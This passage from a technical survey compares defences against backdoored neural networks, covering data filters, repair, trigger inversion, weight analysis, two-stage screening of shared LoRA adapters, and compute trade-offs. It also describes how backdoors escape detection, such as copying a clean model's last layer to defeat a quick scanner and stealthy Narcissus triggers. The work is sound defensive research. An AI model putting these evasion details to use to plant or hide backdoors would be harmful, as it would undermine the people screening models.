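| Spectral signatures | Data filter | 58% | 64% | 16% | 85% |
| Trap and Replace | Traps the backdoor in a part of the network, then replaces that part | 55% | 18% | 15% | 3% |
| I-BAU | Repair | 40% | 25% | 2% | 0.9% |
| NAD | Repair | 65% | 33% | 0.1% | 50% |
| PDB | Plants a defensive backdoor during training | 65% | 37% | – | – |
| Incompatibility clustering | Data filter | 69% | 66% | – | – |
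| AIBD | Repair | 3% | 0.1% | – | – |

On ImageNet, only Metasift stopped the attacks and kept the model useful. BadExpert also kept accuracy high, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. Its accuracy is above the undefended average, possibly because runs on some of the weaker networks failed. I-BAU and NAD left the models no more accurate than guessing, which gives 0.1% with 1,000 classes. NAD's attack success rate of exactly 50% suggests that each network gave the same answer to every image, and that this answer happened to be the attacker's target in half of the runs.

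Metasift did well on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100, where it left accuracy at 12% and the attack success rate rose to 68% when the attacker had poisoned 20% of the data. NAD and PDB did best on CIFAR-100, but neither is useful on ImageNet at these settings. A defender who chose a method by its results on one dataset could easily ruin a model trained on the other.

Some of these defences also harm models that were never attacked. The four CIFAR-100 networks averaged 80% accuracy without poisoning or a defence. I-BAU halved the average to 40%, and NAD lowered it to 68%. Anti-backdoor learning left the average at 80%, although it had ruined most of the backdoor-free CIFAR-10 models in Xu and colleagues' tests. On ImageNet, anti-backdoor learning was harmless without poisoned data, but it reduced accuracy from 70% to 0.2% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

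### Weight analysis and trigger inversion in TrojAI

TrojAI provides the best comparison of the two main ways to detect a backdoor in a finished model, because NIST tested all entries in a round on the same hidden models. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available, while trigger inversion is more powerful but needs far more computation. The table gives the best AUROC they list for each approach in eight rounds.

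| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Three language tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.71 |

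Weight analysis scored clearly higher in round 11, trigger inversion scored clearly higher in rounds 9, 13 and 16, and the other rounds were practically ties. However, the inversion scores for reinforcement learning, including round 16, come from a detector that measures how sensitive a model's decisions are to each part of its input. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this detector doesn't explicitly invert triggers, so only rounds 9 and 13 are clear wins for inversion. In round 9 the weight classifiers had few reference models to learn from, and in round 13 the test models had unfamiliar triggers. Inversion seems to be worth its extra computation mainly when the defender has too few reference models, or when their triggers differ from those in the models being tested.

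There is little evidence from large language models. Two teams achieved perfect scores in a 2024 round, but one of them measured how strongly a model had memorised particular sequences, which is not trigger inversion in the usual sense. Reese and colleagues report running times beside one team's weight-analysis scores but not beside the inversion scores, so the programme compares accuracy much more precisely than running time.

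Weight analysis gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, which a supplier can dispute, whereas anyone with the model can test the candidate trigger found by trigger inversion. However, if the inversion looks for the wrong kind of pattern, more search steps won't fix it.

A detector may also need new set-up work for each kind of model. The programme's testers ran detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the image classifiers from the other two rounds, and many did much worse than on those from their own round. One team's round 3 entries did well on round 3 but poorly on both of the others. Another team's entries became more general with each round, so the problem is not inevitable, but a good score in one round is weak evidence of how a detector will do on the next batch of models.

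### The families side by side

The following table lists the compute each defense needs for a ten-class CIFAR-10 model, in forward-pass equivalents. Where that amount depends on settings, the table uses the illustrative figure worked out for that family of defenses.

| Family | Set-up | Per model | Per input | Access | Clean data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | Little or none | 960,000, rising with the number of classes | None | Weights and gradients; far more queries without them | Small sample | Misses triggers of a form it doesn't search for |
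| Weight inspection with reference models | Dozens to thousands of training runs | Up to about 1,000 | None | Usually weights; MNTD needs only outputs | Enough to train the reference models | Unreliable on unfamiliar architectures, tasks and triggers |
| Filtering by repeated queries | Choosing a threshold | None | 10 to 100 | Outputs | Small sample or none | The expense never ends, and clean inputs trigger false alarms |
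| Purification | Training or downloading auxiliary networks | None, unless the purifier has to suit the model | From about one pass to 10,000 | Often outputs only | Varies from none to thousands of images | Lowers accuracy on clean inputs |
| Repair | None | 75,000 to 1.6 million | None | Weights and gradients | About 2,500 labelled images | The defender can't confirm that it worked |
| Defended training | None | 25 to 180 million | None | Control of training | Usually no separate set | Slow, and may discard good data |
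| Training from scratch | None | 15 million | None | Control of training | The full trusted dataset | Few defenders have the data |

The access and clean-data requirements in the table usually rule out more options than the costs do. Someone who downloads a checkpoint and has 2,500 clean images can choose between inversion and repair, and can add a filter. Without those images, they can't use the usual forms of repair, however much computing power they have.

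### Where one family overtakes another

A filter that runs 100 altered copies of every input through the network uses 100 forward passes per input. If an alternative defense requires a one-time computation equal to N forward passes, the filter will have used as much computation after N/100 inputs.

| Alternative | One-off cost | Inputs, filter with 100 copies | Inputs, filter with 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
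| Repair by fine-tuning | 75,000 | 750 | 7,500 |
| Trigger scan | 960,000 | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| Fresh training | 15 million | 150,000 | 1.5 million |

A hospital that classifies 200 medical images a day would pass the trigger-scan figure after 48 days and the fresh-training figure after about two years. A website that classifies a million images a day would pass both within four hours.

These break-even points assume that the model stays the same. A scan covers only the weights examined, so each update requires another scan, while a filter of this kind needs at most a new threshold. If a model serves fewer than 9,600 inputs between updates, the 100-copy filter takes less computation than repeated scans. A specialist model with a few hundred users and weekly updates could fall below that limit.

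A trigger scan takes almost 13 times as much computation as the short repair. Repairing every model without scanning would therefore take less computation, but it can lower the accuracy of clean models. For a defender with 1,000 downloaded models, nearly all of them clean, scanning first would take an additional 960 million forward-pass equivalents and avoid that loss in nearly all of them.

If training 100 reference models takes 1.5 billion equivalents and each check then takes 1,000, the total falls below that of separate trigger scans after

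1.5 billion ÷ (960,000 − 1,000) ≈ 1,564 models

A company that downloads ten classifiers a year would never reach that number.

The alternatives provide different protection, so one that takes less total compute isn't necessarily better. For example, a repair remains when a user copies the model's weights, but a user who copies a filtered model and runs it without the filter has no protection.

### Screening in two stages

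A repository can save most of the scanning time by giving every model a quick test and scanning only the suspicious ones. If *M* is the number of models, *t*₁ the time for the quick test, *t*₂ the time for the scan and *q* the share of models that the quick test flags, the screen takes

time = *M* × (*t*₁ + *q*·*t*₂)

If a one-second test flags 2% of 10,000 models for a scan that takes an hour per model, the tests take 2.8 hours and scanning the 200 flagged models takes 200 hours. The total is about 203 hours, compared with 10,000 hours for scanning every model.

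Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick test and trigger inversion to verify the result. A quick test is most needed for the small adapters that people share online to customise language models. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) argues that existing defences are unsuitable for screening these adapters at the scale of a public hub, because they filter training data, run the model, require a clean reference or perform computationally intensive trigger inversion. It proposes analysing only the adapter's weights.

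CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products and is describing its own work, so this is not independent evidence that the approach is accurate.

The saving comes at a price, because a model that passes the quick test never reaches the scan. Its misses are therefore final. If the quick test detects a share *d*₁ of backdoored models, and the scan detects a share *d*₂ of those it receives, the screen as a whole detects

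overall detection = *d*₁ × *d*₂

This cannot exceed *d*₁, even with a perfect scan. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 models have backdoors, the scan detects 95% of the backdoored models it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, and the two tests make independent errors. The table compares four ways to use the tests, including one with a more sensitive quick test that flags 10% of models instead of 2%.

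| Procedure | Time | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every model | 10,000 hours | 95 | 495 |
| Quick test only, 2% flagged | 3 hours | 90 | 110 |
| Quick test (2% flagged), then scan | 203 hours | 86 | 6 |
| Quick test (10% flagged), then scan | 1,003 hours | 93 | 45 |

The two-stage screen misses nine more backdoored models than the full scan but raises 6 false alarms instead of 495. If staff have to investigate every alarm, this reduction may matter more than the 9,800 hours of scanning. The more sensitive quick test finds about eight more backdoors but takes another 800 hours, or roughly 105 hours for each one. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm a backdoored model could do.

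The assumption of independent errors is optimistic. A faint backdoor may be hard to find both in the weights and by searching for a trigger, so the scan may do worse than its average on difficult cases. More seriously, an attacker needs to defeat only the quick test. Copying the last layer of a clean model cut DFBScanner's detection rate on CIFAR-10 to 11.7%. If all 100 attackers did this, a screen with DFBScanner as its quick test would pass about 88 backdoored models without running the scan on them.

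It is also difficult to choose a reliable quick test. Detectors that need no data are fast and easy to automate, but existing ones are often unreliable. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 30,000 models on which they failed for most pre-trained models, the kind that public repositories offer.

Scanning a random sample of the models that passed would catch few of the backdoored models that the quick test missed. With ten backdoored models among the 9,800 that passed, 98 random scans would find at least one about 10% of the time. If backdoors were common, the sample could still reveal that the quick test had failed completely.

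The same arithmetic applies to filters. If a simple check adds one forward pass to every input, and only 2% of inputs go on to a test that runs 100 copies through the model, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 extra passes per input, compared with 100 if every input took the full test. Here too, any triggered input that passes the simple check reaches the model without further testing.

### Whether more computation buys more protection

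Across different methods, defences that use more computation do not reliably protect better. On ImageNet, the three defences that ran out of time gave no protection. Reese and colleagues reproduce seven entries from TrojAI's late-2024 leaderboard for repairing language models. The slowest took 19 hours and had the lowest fidelity, 0.22. The best took 5.2 hours and scored 0.52, while the organisers' own example took 4.5 hours and came third with 0.45.

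The best entry still left an average attack success rate of 66%. Another entry lowered the rate to 41%, but its models then answered only 25% of questions correctly on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, no better than guessing. These results give no reason to think that a longer running time means a better defense, though seven entries are too few for a statistical conclusion and the times may include work common to all of them.

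Giving a method more computation or data usually improves its results, with diminishing returns. PSMA, a TrojAI method, compares each input's internal values with those of reference images to decide whether to reject the input. Its decisions were correct 81% of the time with one reference image, 87% with ten, 89% with 100 and 90% with 300. TopoTrigger, which reconstructs several candidate triggers and uses a trained classifier to judge them, became about ten percentage points more accurate with every tenfold increase in the number of training models. At 15 million forward-pass equivalents per model, going from 100 training models to 1,000 would take another 13.5 billion.

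Defenders may also need computation to tune a defence's settings. Abad and colleagues kept the defaults in their survey because they considered this the only fair and realistic choice, but they accept that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. Researchers usually choose defaults by experiment and seldom explain how to adapt them to a new dataset. The collapse of NAD on ImageNet may therefore be due to unsuitable settings as much as to a flaw in the method.

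To measure how well the defaults transfer, they calculated the mean absolute difference score (MADS) for each defence:

MADS = average over experiments and datasets of |attack success rate on the dataset − mean rate across datasets|

If attacks succeed 10%, 20% and 60% of the time on three datasets, the mean is 30% and the score, which is the average distance from that mean, is (20 + 10 + 30) ÷ 3 = 20 points. A low score means the defence behaves consistently across datasets. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the lowest scores, but the first two had badly damaged the ImageNet models and PDB had failed on ImageNet altogether. A defence can therefore get a low score by reliably destroying the model, so the score is meaningful only alongside clean accuracy.

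Random variation adds to the uncertainty. In ten repetitions of one CIFAR-100 experiment, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half. A low rate from a single run may therefore be due to chance. Repeating all 2,798 runs ten times would take 1,700 days of computing time, and the survey had already used up a full year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

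The type of attack also made a large difference. Against simple, localised triggers on CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD reduced attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus, an attack that leaves all the training labels correct and uses triggers that are hard to notice, was much harder to stop. AIBD and Metasift suppressed it only by reducing accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace offered the best compromise, with 22% attack success and 53% accuracy.

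Detectors had similar trouble. Abad and colleagues planted backdoors in ten models and scanned them with Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN. Four of the researchers had helped to develop BAN. The detectors found successful attacks that used simple patches but missed successful Narcissus attacks. A longer search would probably not have helped, since the detectors look for traces that conspicuous triggers leave.

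A defense that stops a difficult attack can still fail against an easy one. Incompatibility clustering let through 94% of attacks on CIFAR-100 that used BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in the survey. Yet published tests concentrate on a few old attacks. The five most common all date from 2021 or earlier, and only 9 of the 183 papers report how stealthy their test attacks were.

The hardest test for a defence is an attacker who knows how it works. By the survey's count, about 58% of defences were tested against such attackers (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), although its introduction says researchers almost never consider them. A defence that passes has still faced only the attacks its developers thought of. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no defender with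 a realistic amount of computing power can detect.
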